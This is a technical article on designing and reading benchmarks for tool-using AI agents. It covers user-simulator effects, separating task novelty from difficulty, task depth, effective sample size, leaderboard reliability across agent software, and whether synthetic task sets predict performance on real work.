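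In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and changed only the model playing the customer. Across seven of these simulators, the average score ranged from 0.64 to 0.80, and the retail score from 0.59 to 0.89. Some simulators broke their instructions by abandoning or changing the customer's goal, and the agent's success rate was then 52 points lower on average. More often, they gave information before the agent asked for it. The agent then made about one fewer tool call in successful conversations, so the task had become easier, but the score barely changed.

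Changing the simulator does not always affect scores much. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), switching from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5 as the simulator changed a GPT-4o agent's success rate by nearly nine points. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent's scores had a standard deviation of only about two points across simulators. *GAUGE* (2026) reports lower scores when GPT-5.4 played the customer than when Claude Sonnet did, but found that favouritism within a model family did not explain how 25 agents ranked.

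A tester can't rely on the usual quality checks to find out whether a simulated user favours one agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) deliberately made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, but none of the three existing sets of checks detected it. It is safer to run every agent with at least two simulators from different developers and report the results from each.

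Plain simulated customers can also be easier to deal with than real people, so they should not be treated as the norm, nor hardened customers as unfair. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and gave too much information at once, and agents succeeded more often with them than with people.

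### Crossing novelty with difficulty

The remedy is to vary novelty and difficulty separately. The tester needs four sets of tasks, which are familiar and new tasks, each in a plain and a hardened version. Suppose the library agent gets these scores:

| | Plain | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| New | 0.80 | 0.40 |

A tester who compared only familiar plain tasks with new hardened ones would report a score drop of 0.50. In the full table, novelty lowers the score by 0.10 on plain tasks and 0.15 on hardened ones, while hardening lowers it by 0.35 on familiar tasks and 0.40 on new ones. On average, novelty accounts for 0.125 of the drop and hardening for 0.375.

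Novelty appears to lower the success rate slightly more on hardened tasks than on plain ones, but the evidence is weak. With 100 tasks in each set and one attempt at each, the difference of 0.05 between the two effects has a standard error of nearly 0.09. The comparison also reverses when performance is measured in odds (successes divided by failures), which novelty divides by 2.25 on the plain tasks and by 1.83 on the hardened ones.

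The design works only if the new plain tasks are no harder than the familiar plain ones. The tester should choose new tool sequences with the same number of calls and state changes as the familiar ones. Both rows also need the same hardening model, the same kinds of trap and the same simulators. When a hardened task fails its checks, TASTE uses a milder version or keeps the plain one. If this happens more often in one row, the hardened sets are not comparable.

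Keren and colleagues have three of the four sets for AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate apps and there is no simulated customer. These are the percentages of tasks completed:

| Agent | Old | New plain | New hardened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.5% | 86% | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 84% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 79.2% | 84% | 60% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 41.7% | 84% | 54% |

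Claude scored 1.5 points lower on the new plain tasks than on the old tasks, while the other three agents scored higher. Hardening the new tasks then lowered every agent's score by 24 to 34 points. These results show no sign that new tool combinations caused trouble. However, there were only 24 old tasks, and each agent ran once. TASTE also deliberately makes its plain tasks unambiguous, so they may be easier than the old ones, which could hide a real drop in performance from novelty. The comparison lacks hardened versions of the old tasks, which would show whether hardening lowers scores as much on familiar work.

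Someone who controls the agent's training can also train it on harder tasks and test it on easier ones. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts ALFWorld's household chores into three levels by the number of sub-goals they need, and describes training on one level and testing on the others with the same tools. Training on easy chores and testing on hard ones mixes novelty with difficulty, as Ferraz and colleagues' split does. The reverse order avoids this, because a lower score on the easier chores can't come from their having more sub-goals.

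If neither approach is possible, the tester can predict each task's difficulty from its features and check whether agents do worse on new tasks than predicted. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) uses such gaps to look for hidden factors. It warns that a common accuracy measure for these predictions can stay high even when the difficulty estimates are poor. It also treats contamination as one form of difficulty, since a task is easier for a model that has trained on it. A prediction fitted to familiar tasks would therefore include some of the benefit of familiarity.

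### Work and depth

Matching tasks by length is harder than it sounds. Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, studied tasks in which an agent types commands at a terminal. They describe a task by two quantities. Its work is the number of operations it needs when the state of the environment is known. Its depth is the number of turns that must happen one after another, because the agent can't choose the next commands until it has read the last output. Formally, the depth is

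D* = min_π max_e n_π(e),

where n_π(e) is the number of turns that strategy π needs from starting state e. The maximum covers all the starting states that fit what the agent has been told. In words, D* is the smallest number of turns that is enough whichever of those states turns out to be the real one.

If the library agent can make several tool calls in one turn, it can look up Ana and *Emma* together, then list Ana's loans, then return *Dracula* and lend *Emma*. Ana's task therefore has a work of five and a depth of three. Returning ten books from a returns box, when the agent is given their copy numbers, has a work of ten but a depth of one. Depth also depends on the interface. An agent that could write a program to pick out the overdue book might complete Ana's task in a single turn.

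Nobody can calculate D* exactly for a real task, so Huang and colleagues estimated it. They told the agent how many turns it had, stopped it when it reached the limit, and recorded the smallest limit at which it succeeded. The limits were 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80. They took the lower result from two models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, because some models are bad at combining commands into fewer turns. They measured work by counting the lines in the reference solution.

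They applied this to 734 tasks from six datasets, four of them generated and two written or reviewed by people. Of the 296 generated tasks that DeepSeek solved, 94% needed no more than three turns. In two of the generated sets, nearly nine in ten needed only one turn, so the agent could send every command without reading any output. The reported average for one of these sets, TMax, was 16.3 turns. Turn counts recorded without a tight limit are misleading because the agent may check its work or proceed in small steps. Across the six datasets, more than half of the tasks that took DeepSeek 6 to 10 turns without a limit could be done in one turn.

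Long reference solutions were misleading too. Those for the generated tasks had a median of 68 lines, against 17 for the human-made ones, but the generated tasks were no more likely to need five or more turns. Other models succeeded less often on human-made tasks with greater depth (rank correlation −0.31 after adjusting for work). The number of turns an agent took was not clearly related to success after adjusting for depth. Only tasks with both high work and high depth were noticeably harder than the rest.

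This estimate can overstate a task's depth, because an agent may fail a hard task twice even with enough turns. That would create a false link between depth and difficulty. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only tasks that DeepSeek had solved in both of its unlimited runs, and the correlation strengthened to −0.43. There is no estimate for tasks that DeepSeek never solved, which include about three quarters of the tasks sampled from two of the generated sets.

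Huang and colleagues also generated 105 deeper tasks. Most had six parts, each building on the state left by the previous one. DeepSeek solved 54 of the tasks, and 44 of those took at least 40 turns. Splitting a task into parts adds turns by itself, as does having a customer make one request at a time. To check for the effect of splitting, Huang and colleagues merged the parts of 25 tasks into single instructions, and depth did not fall for 17 of them.

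In autumn 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 47% on these tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 44% and GLM-5.3-Flash 17%. Claude's score leaves out 15 tasks and GPT's leaves out 7, mostly because of refusals on security grounds. The models were much closer on individual parts of the tasks. Claude completed about 88% of the parts it reached and GLM 74%, which works out to 47% and 16% for completing six parts in a row. An agent could therefore score much lower on new tasks that have more dependent steps than the familiar ones, even if it handled each step almost as well as before.

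### People as a check on difficulty

A tester can also check whether new tasks are harder by giving both sets to people. If people do equally well on both and the agent does not, the new tasks are probably not harder in general. Ideally, people would attempt a sample from each of the four sets, so that the tester could compare how much novelty and hardening lower people's scores and the agent's.

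People's difficulty ratings predict models' success better than a generator's labels do. The people who wrote the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 rated them easy, medium or hard, and Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.46 between these ratings and models' success rates. For the difficulty labels in three generated sets, the correlation was between −0.07 and −0.11. A tester therefore can't assume that tasks are hard just because the generator was asked for hard ones.

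Ratings don't measure performance, and even human performance is a limited guide to how hard a task is for a model, because different things are hard for people and models. A person may take an hour to count late deliveries in an 800-row log that an agent could process with one short program, but have little trouble with a customer who contradicts himself. Equal human scores would therefore not prove that two sets of tasks are equally hard for a model.

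The tasks may not be new to people in the same way either. Anyone who has used a library knows roughly what Ana wants, and after ten tasks they will know the desk as well. Each person should therefore do only a few tasks, in random order, with the same tools and policy as the agent, which means the check needs many people. With 30 human attempts at each set and a success rate of 90%, each score has a standard error of more than five points, so the check could easily miss a real 10-point difference between familiar and new tasks.

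## Measuring generalisation and reading the results

Once the tasks are solvable and the verifiers accurate, the tester can measure the generalisation gap in six steps:

1. List the task families that the claim covers, and draw the ones to test at random, or at least without knowing how agents do on them.
2. Hold out whole families. None of their tasks should be in the agent's training data, in the examples in its prompt, or among the tasks its developer uses for debugging.
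3. Choose familiar families that need about as many calls and state changes. If the new tasks contain traps, use the two-by-two design of familiar and new tasks, plain and hardened.
4. Fix the agent software, which is the program around the model that shows it the tools, carries out its calls and decides what it remembers. Researchers also call this a scaffold or harness. Fix the prompt, the user simulator and the limits on turns, time and money as well.
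5. Attempt every task the same number of times, with a reset before each attempt.
6. Calculate a score for each family, average the families, and publish both.

The last step matters because an average can hide large differences between families. Suppose the library agent scores 90% on familiar families and averages 65% on four held-out ones. Its scores on those four might be 95% when a member asks if a book is in, 90% when she returns two books at once, 60% when she passes a book to someone else, and 15% when she will give up a book only if the one she wants is on the shelf. The average doesn't show the serious weakness in the last family, which the developer could investigate.

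The 65% is also very uncertain. The four scores have a standard deviation of 37 points, so their average has a standard error of 18 points. The 25-point gap could easily be due to chance in which four families the tester drew.

Repeated attempts reduce the noise from the agent's randomness, but provide no information about task families the agent hasn't tried. If money is short and the tester doesn't need pass^k, it is better spent on more families than on more attempts.

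### Effective sample size

An agent that takes back the wrong book from Ana will probably do the same to Ben, because their tasks come from one template. Ben's result therefore adds little to Ana's. Survey researchers have the same problem when they interview several people in each household. They correct for it by calculating an effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of tasks, m is the number in each family, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same family. If ρ is 0, every task counts in full. If ρ is 1, the tasks in a family all pass or all fail together, and the effective sample size is just the number of families.

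The formula follows from the variance of an average. If each result has variance σ², the average of n independent results has variance σ²/n. But each result also has a covariance of ρσ² with each of the other m − 1 results in its family, and including these covariances makes the variance of the average σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/n.

ClawForge, for example, has 362 tasks in 17 families, or about 21 per family. If ρ is 0.3, its effective sample size is about 51. A score of 45% would then have a standard error of 7 points, compared with 2.6 points for 362 independent tasks. The 0.3 is an assumption, and the effective sample size would be about 120 if ρ were 0.1 and about 32 if it were 0.5.

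Generating more tasks from the same templates barely increases the effective sample size. Doubling the size of each family would raise it from 51 to 54, and adding still more tasks could never raise it above 17/0.3, or about 57. Spreading the original 362 tasks over 34 families would raise it to 93.

Once the tester has results, they can estimate the standard error from them without guessing ρ. A program can draw 17 families at random from the 17, allowing repeats, average their scores, and do this thousands of times. The standard deviation of these averages estimates the standard error, although it tends to be too small when there are only a few families. To compare two agents, the program should resample the difference between their scores in each family, which usually gives a more precise answer because both agents attempted the same tasks.

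All this assumes that the claim goes beyond the families in the test. If a library only ever got the four kinds of request above, the test would cover every family, and the only uncertainty would be about the tasks within each one.

### When more tasks don't make a ranking more reliable

A test uses a sample of agent software as well as a sample of tasks, and the choice of software can decide which model scores higher. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested several combinations of model and software on a corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard, where an agent has to get a published paper's code running and answer questions about the results. With CORE-Agent, the software that came with the benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and GPT-5.4 scored 51.3%. With OpenCode, a general coding tool, GPT-5.4 led by 84.6% to 82.1%, though it ran at a higher reasoning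 setting than it had with CORE-Agent. With OpenAI's Codex CLI, at the original setting, GPT-5.4 scored 94.9%. Adding more tasks of the same kind would not settle which model is better.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, measured how common this problem is. The paper's subtitle is "More Tasks Won't (Always) Fix an Agent Leaderboard". Most of the data came from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), and consisted of 29,923 attempts by 54 models, using 13 pieces of agent software, on nine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues split the variation in results into parts due to the model, the task, the software and their combinations. For one benchmark, the reliability of a ranking of models is

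reliability = V_M / (V_M + V_MT/t + V_MS/s + V_R/(ts)),

where t is the number of tasks and s the number of pieces of software. V_M is the variance between models that persists whatever the task or software. V_MT is the variance that comes from some models being better at some tasks, V_MS the variance from some models suiting some software, and V_R everything else. A reliability of 1 means that a new set of tasks and software would give the same ranking. Adding tasks shrinks the two terms divided by t, but leaves V_MS/s as it was.

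The reliability of model rankings ranged from 0.148 to 0.841 across the nine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that adding even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability by no more than about 0.10. For Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 web tasks, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

Rankings of fixed pairs, such as GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI, were far more reliable, at 0.935 to 0.994. These figures show that new tasks from the same benchmark would put the pairs in nearly the same order. They don't measure whether that order would hold for other kinds of tasks.

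Using more benchmarks improved reliability more than using more tasks. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each benchmark, for $8,144, should give a reliability of 0.71. The pooled estimates also matched the rankings on four other benchmarks better than a simple average of scores did, though three of these comparisons had only six or seven models.

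Each benchmark had only two or three pieces of software, so the estimates of how much software matters are imprecise. For Online-Mind2Web, the reliability of rankings from one piece of software to another was 0.151, with a 95% interval of 0.004 to 0.577. Still, the general result suggests that running one generator for longer is a poor way to improve a test. A second generator built on different principles would probably add more than another ten thousand tasks from the first. To make a claim about a model rather than one product, a tester also needs to run the model in more than one piece of software.

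### Training a small model in one environment

The cleanest evidence on generalisation comes from small models, because researchers can control what they practise on. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two sizes of Qwen2.5, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, in one environment at a time. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. They then tested each trained model in all five environments, averaging over eight attempts. These are the results for the larger model:

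| Trained in | Score there, before and after | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| WebShop, an online shop | 28.6, 86.5 | +4.8 |
| SearchQA, questions to answer with a search engine | 31.2, 46.1 | +5.9 |
| TextCraft, making items in a version of Minecraft | 33.6, 80.9 | +6.7 |
| ALFWorld, household chores | 26.6, 92.0 | +3.1 |
| BabyAI, moving around a grid | 67.0, 88.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the larger model gained 41 points in environments where it had trained and 3.4 points in unfamiliar ones. The smaller model gained 51 and 3.3 points, respectively. Of the 40 scores in unfamiliar environments, 28 rose and 12 fell.

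The average change is small, but some individual changes are large. Training on SearchQA raised the larger model's WebShop score by 18 points, which Xi and colleagues attribute to both tasks depending on good searches. Training on BabyAI lowered the same score from 28.59 to 10.25. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think that the model came to depend on it, then struggled in WebShop, which has no such list. This is plausible, but the smaller model had the same training and its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. Either the smaller model didn't pick up the habit, or the result depends on something else about the training. Finding out would take several training runs with each model size.

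Xi and colleagues also split each environment's tasks into easy and hard. Training only on easy ALFWorld chores raised the larger model's score on the hard ones from 21.4 to 89.7. By contrast, Ferraz and colleagues' fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B scored only 21.3% on harder ALFWorld chores. The training methods may explain some of the difference, but the two studies also held out different things. Xi and colleagues sorted individual tasks by how often the untrained model solved them, so the same type of chore could be in both groups. Ferraz and colleagues held out whole types. How well an agent appears to generalise can therefore depend heavily on whether the tester holds out individual tasks or whole types.

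### Changing one thing at a time

Moving a model from a grid to an online shop changes everything at once. Lv and colleagues started with map queries and calculations, and made separate changes to the user's request, the tools, the tools' results, or the whole domain. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate worked examples, and another by reinforcement learning. Both copies were trained on 6,050 tasks and tested on 880. The table gives the accuracy of the final version of each copy. Where three tools were changed in turn, it gives the average.

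| Change | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Request buried in irrelevant text | 75.2% | 61.0% |
| Tool names replaced with random identifiers | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| Order of tools reversed | 39.7% | 43.6% |
| A tool returns nothing, but another would work | 55.2% | 62.5% |
| A tool reports that it is obsolete and names its replacement | 57.3% | 89.1% |
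| Medical registration instead of map queries | 59.2% | 87.8% |

Reinforcement learning held up better under most changes, and Lv and colleagues argue that it teaches a model to pay attention to what the tools return. The second row is an exception, because irrelevant text lowered the reinforcement-learning model's score by 30 points and the supervised model's by only seven, so neither method generalises better in every respect.

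The order of the tools mattered more than the subject. The reinforcement-learning model lost less than four points in a completely new domain with the same chain of steps, but 48 points when the chain was reversed in the old domain. A novelty ranking that puts new domains at the top would therefore put these two changes in the wrong order.

Lv and colleagues also tested what happened when a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it. The supervised model reported that it couldn't do the task in only 0.2% of cases. After they added altered examples to its training, including some with unrecoverable errors, the figure rose to 99.6%. An apparent failure to generalise may therefore be due to missing training examples, which a developer can add quite easily. Once the developer has added them, the same test no longer measures how the agent handles something new.

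### Frontier agents on new subjects and new software

In 2025, CORE-Bench Hard was still difficult. GPT-5 scored 26.7% and GPT-4.1 scored 33.3% in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, both with CORE-Agent. Agents have since saturated the benchmark. Nadgir and colleagues looked through the logs of successful agents and found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts in 20, such as an answer already saved in an output file. Even on their corrected set of 39 tasks, several agents scored 97% or more.

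Nadgir and colleagues then tested whether this ability extended to other subjects. The papers in the original set came from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. The new set, CORE-Bench OOD (for "out of distribution"), has 19 tasks, of which ten are from engineering, five from physics, two from economics and two from computer science. The team ran 12 agents on it, all using Codex CLI, with models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 and various settings. Scores ranged from 84.2% to 100% and averaged 90.8%, compared with 94.0% for the same agents on the corrected original set.

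The three-point gap is less than one task out of 19, so there is no sign of a serious loss. But with so few tasks, a score of 94.7% has a 95% confidence interval from 75.4% to 99.1%, so the real drop could be ten points or more. The researchers also examined the tasks that these 12 runs had failed, then removed five and regraded one. This was a sensible way to find broken tasks, but it could only raise scores, because it would miss any fault that let an agent pass.

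The procedure also changed little in the new subjects. The agent still reads the instructions, installs the packages, runs the code and looks up a number. The result is evidence that these agents can reproduce papers in more fields, but not that they can do other kinds of research work.

*Running the Gauntlet* tests agents on 100 tasks in five professional applications that agent benchmarks seldom cover: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while people who were not experts in the software completed over 80%.

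The high human score makes it unlikely that many of the tasks are broken. It doesn't show that the agents failed because the software was unfamiliar, since the tasks also demand skills that the benchmark's designers chose for being underexplored, such as following events over time and reasoning about 3D shapes. An agent that can't tell which of two objects is in front would fail in any 3D program, even one it had trained on. To separate the two causes, the tester would need tasks with the same visual demands in popular software. The 100 tasks also cover only five applications, so they are worth about 15 independent tasks if ρ is 0.3. That is enough to establish a gap of 60 points between agents and people, but not to rank agents a few points apart.

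### Environments with unknown rules

In all of these tests, the agent can read what its tools do or at least knows its goal. Other researchers withhold the rules and measure how fast an agent works them out. This tests a different ability, learning during the task. An agent might fail its first attempt in an unfamiliar environment but do very well by its fifth.

For *Learn2Play Bench*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 text games with rules that nobody could guess. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted and hard work doesn't. An agent plays each game five or ten times and can use what it remembers from earlier attempts. The main measure of learning is the slope, the average gain in score from one attempt to the next.

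In ten of the games, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same. Li and colleagues compared these with versions in which nothing changed. Claude Sonnet 5's slope fell from 4.90 points per attempt to 2.23 when the details changed. Claude Opus 5's fell only from 4.10 to 3.51, and Qwen 3.8 Max learned slightly faster with the changes than without. Some agents remembered the menu position of a successful choice and kept picking it after the menu changed, which is the same mistake as always taking back copy B1.

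Li and colleagues also report that the best people scored 84.3, while the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 80.1. This comparison favours the people because the 84.3 uses the best of 21 to 30 players in each game, whereas the 80.1 is an average over three trials. The top five players averaged 75.1, below both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

The choice of software mattered here too. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 74.3 in Codex but 57.0 in OpenCode, well behind Kimi K3 at 68.5. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) found a still larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games with no instructions. Scores on these games take account of how many moves an agent needs compared with a person playing for the first time. The software in *Schema* has the model write its theory of a game as a program, check the program against everything it has seen, use it to plan moves, and stop as soon as a prediction fails.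 On the 25 public games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code and 99.2% with the new software. Someone who saw only the 58.7% might have concluded that the model couldn't cope with unfamiliar environments.

A library desk could also test learning. If the tester removed the two-book limit from the written policy but had `lend_book` refuse a third loan, an agent might discover the limit while serving Ana and remember it for Ben. In an ordinary generalisation test, the software has to wipe the agent's memory between tasks to prevent this, or the later tasks in a held-out family will no longer be new to the agent.

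### Reconciling the results

Xi and colleagues and Lv and colleagues both trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, but the gains transferred to new tasks far more in one study than in the other. In the map experiments, training added 62 points on the original queries and 61 on medical registration, so nearly all of the gain carried over. In the five environments, only about 8% of the gain carried over. This is probably because every medical tool did the same job as a map tool under another name, while online shopping and Minecraft crafting have almost nothing in common.

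CORE-Bench OOD is closer to the medical case, with a new subject and an old procedure, and its scores also held up. Keren and colleagues' AppWorld results fit this pattern, since agents did about as well on plain new tasks as on old ones. *Running the Gauntlet* is the outlier among the tests of stronger agents. Its tasks are both new and visually demanding, so it doesn't contradict the others, but it also can't show that new software alone makes agents fail.

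The studies by Xi, Lv and their colleagues used small models from 2024 trained on one narrow set of tasks. They show the effects of narrow training, but are a poor guide to the size of the gap for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which has probably trained in many environments. Xi and colleagues found that training in all five environments together gave consistently strong results in each. The tests of stronger agents are hard to interpret for a different reason, which is that nobody outside the companies knows how familiar the models were with physics code or circuit designers. A frontier developer could fix this by keeping a few environments out of training and publishing the scores for each family, familiar and held-out, from the same software.

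## How well synthetic tasks stand for real work

Suppose a library hears that an agent passed 65% of its held-out tasks, and wants to know how well the agent would serve its own members. That depends on three separate questions:

- Soundness: can each task be solved, and does the verifier mark it correctly?
- Resemblance: are the tasks, taken together, like the requests that members bring to the desk?
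- Prediction: do agents' scores on the tasks show how they would do with real members?

A set of tasks can be unrepresentative even if each task is sound. The library agent's 65% was the average of its scores on four task families: 95%, 90%, 60% and 15%. If those families make up 60%, 30%, 8% and 2% of real members' requests, the agent should succeed on about 89% of requests.

Even with the right mix, the 89% may be wrong. Real members may be vaguer than simulated ones, and agents in the τ-bench experiments succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people. But a task set can be useful even if it doesn't resemble real work. A set of only the hardest requests would underestimate every agent's success rate but might still rank the agents correctly.

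### Measuring resemblance

Wang, Maddi and colleagues (2026), in *SynAE*, describe software that compares a synthetic set of agent tasks with a real one. It is meant for companies whose real conversations are too private or too few to use as a test. Each item in a set is a recorded conversation with reference tool calls, a final answer or both. The software measures three properties:

- Validity is the share of items whose reference calls or answers do what the user asked. A language model judges this by default. On 100 items its agreement with people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.61, so the measure is itself imperfect.
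- Fidelity is how closely the synthetic set matches the real one in its wording, tool use and answers, and in how agents score on it.
- Diversity is how much the items differ from one another. It can be calculated without any real data.

For tool use, the software compares how often each tool appears in the two sets. The total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ |P(t) − Q(t)|,

where P(t) and Q(t) are tool t's shares of the calls in the real and synthetic sets. Suppose `return_book` makes up 30% of calls in real library requests and 10% in generated ones, `lend_book` makes up 10% and 30%, and the other tools match. The distance is then 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1. The same calculation, applied to which tool comes next after a given run of tools, shows whether the order of calls has changed.

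One measure of diversity is the Vendi score,

Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ),

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between every pair of items, divided by the number of items. The result is roughly the number of distinct items. It is 1 if all the items are the same, and equals the number of items if no two have anything in common.

### Damaging a dataset on purpose

To test these measures, Wang and colleagues took three existing benchmarks as their "real" data and corrupted them by known amounts. The benchmarks were T1 (225 conversations about tourist attractions), BFCL (200 function-calling conversations) and ACP (260 planning questions). The researchers hid 10% to 90% of the words and had a language model fill the gaps, replaced some items with copies of one conversation, and swapped correct tool calls or answers for wrong ones. They also had models write new conversations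 from a few examples.

The measures mostly responded as they should. Validity fell almost exactly in line with the share of wrong answers. A T1 set made entirely from one conversation had a Vendi score of 1. Nearly all of its answers were close to real ones, but only 0.4% of the real answers had a close match in the set.

Measures of the same property can also disagree. When a model filled in 90% of the words in T1, the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, rose from 9.8 to 25.0 for the conversations. But another measure of diversity, the entropy of the mix of cities and types of attraction, fell from 4.26 to 2.55. That is like going from about 71 equally common combinations to about 13. The new conversations apparently had more varied wording but covered a narrower range of requests.

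Making a dataset more diverse can make it less valid. Wang and colleagues removed most of the T1 conversations about certain attractions, such as sport and food, then tried to restore the balance by changing keywords in the remaining conversations. Diversity improved, but validity dropped to 82%. For example, a user whose request had been changed to sporting attractions might still get the original reply, which asked whether they preferred museums or concerts.

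### When the ranking holds but little else does

On T1, the ranking of agents matched the original exactly at four of the five levels of word-hiding. Wang and colleagues explain that more capable models kept beating less capable ones even when the order in which they used tools changed.

This is weak evidence that synthetic sets rank agents correctly, because it covers only three small agents, with 1, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Three agents in random order would match the original ranking one time in six. The T1 set made from a single conversation also reproduced the original ranking, as did the equivalent ACP set, even though the agents' success rates on that ACP set differed from the originals by 46 percentage points on average. At every level of word-hiding, two neighbouring agents swapped places on BFCL, and the ACP ranking did not exactly match the original.

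Success rates can change a lot even when the ranking of agents holds. Wang and colleagues also generated versions of T1 with NeMo, Nvidia's commercial tool for synthetic data, using Nvidia's Nemotron model. One agent scored 96% on the original T1, 64% on a version generated with little randomness, and 30% on one generated with more. The ranking was correct on the first generated version but not on the second. The first version could therefore have been used to choose between these agents, but it would have given a badly wrong estimate of how often an agent would fail.

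The experiment has two other weaknesses. It used existing benchmarks in place of real data, so it measured how well one test resembles another, not how well either resembles people's requests. Also, Llama 3.1 8B was one of the three agents and generated the reference calls and answers for most of the damaged sets, so it may have had an advantage when judged against its own output.

### Synthetic questions and human ones

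Two studies compared synthetic questions with questions written by people. Neither tested agents, and both used models that are now old, but they show where rankings are likely to fail.

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and a language model uses them to answer a question. They used two public sets of questions and two from the software company Pega, where staff had asked real questions about its products and sales. GPT-4o wrote 100 synthetic questions for each collection.

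They first kept the answering model fixed and varied the retrieval settings, such as whether the program supplied up to one, five or ten passages. To compare the rankings from human and synthetic questions, they used Kendall's tau,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Four settings make six pairs, so reversing one pair gives a tau of 0.67. The average tau was 0.84 with BLEU, which counts the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, and 0.67 with two other measures. This ranking was fairly easy to get right because more passages usually helped on both kinds of question.

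Van Elburg and colleagues then fixed the retrieval settings and compared five answering models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. The rankings from synthetic and human questions differed substantially, and some synthetic rankings were closer to the reverse of the human ranking than to the human ranking itself. The researchers suggest that the form of the question matters more when comparing models, because models differ more in style than retrieval settings do. The synthetic questions were mostly more specific than the human ones. In one set, a person asked how many state parks there are in Virginia, a question whose answer depends on the year, while GPT-4o asked which award a named actor had won at a named film festival in 2009.

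Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, had GPT-4-Turbo recreate parts of two reading tests. DROP asks questions that require counting or arithmetic. CondaQA tests whether a model understands negation by asking the same question about four versions of a passage. For example, in one version a fire destroys everything a man owns except his guitar and his car, and in another it destroys the guitar too. A model gets credit for the set only if it answers correctly for all four versions.

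The table gives each model's score on the human-written questions, then on the generated ones.

| Model | CondaQA, single questions | CondaQA, whole bundles | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 76.7, 79.7 | 39.5, 45.5 | 59.3, 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8, 84.1 | 37.2, 47.7 | 61.7, 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4, 83.1 | 41.9, 52.3 | 74.3, 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0, 81.4 | 51.2, 36.4 | 50.5, 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7, 76.3 | 39.5, 38.6 | 57.9, 75.8 |

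The generated questions were usually easier, by 17 to 24 points on DROP, where the ranking of the five models stayed the same. On CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first on single questions, and Llama from first to last on whole bundles. Chance may explain much of this reshuffling, because each set had only 43 or 44 bundles, judging by the percentages, and each bundle score therefore has a standard error of about seven points. Gill and colleagues had removed invalid and ambiguous questions before this comparison, so these did not cause the drop in difficulty.

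If the same holds for agents, a generated task set will be more reliable for comparing two versions of one agent, such as versions with different turn limits, than for choosing between models from different companies. These results make that plausible, but neither study shows it.

### What one generating model leaves out

A model that writes every task tends to repeat the same few subjects. Wang and colleagues used three open models to generate versions of T1 at five levels of randomness. The original had the equivalent of about 71 equally common combinations of city and attraction type, while the generated versions had between about 10 and 33. More randomness generally increased the variety, but in the Nemotron example it also moved agents' scores further from their scores on the original tasks.

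Different models also favour different subjects. At one setting, 36% of the attractions in Mistral's conversations were about art, compared with about 25% for Nemotron and Llama. Telling the generator what to cover can help. In the experiment with missing attractions, GPT-4o-mini almost restored the original diversity once its prompt named the missing types. But testers can only name the gaps they know about. The coverage measures for tool sequences don't reveal these gaps, since a thousand requests about art museums could use many different sequences.

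Models may also score higher on tasks generated by a model from the same company. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the CondaQA bundles, and all three OpenAI models scored higher on them than on the human-written ones, while Llama and Qwen scored lower. This pattern did not appear on DROP, where Llama gained the most. van Elburg and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's questions favoured GPT-4o's style, but they did not test this separately. The evidence is mixed, as it was for generated agent tasks, so it is safest to use generators from at least two companies and check whether the ranking depends on which one wrote the tasks.

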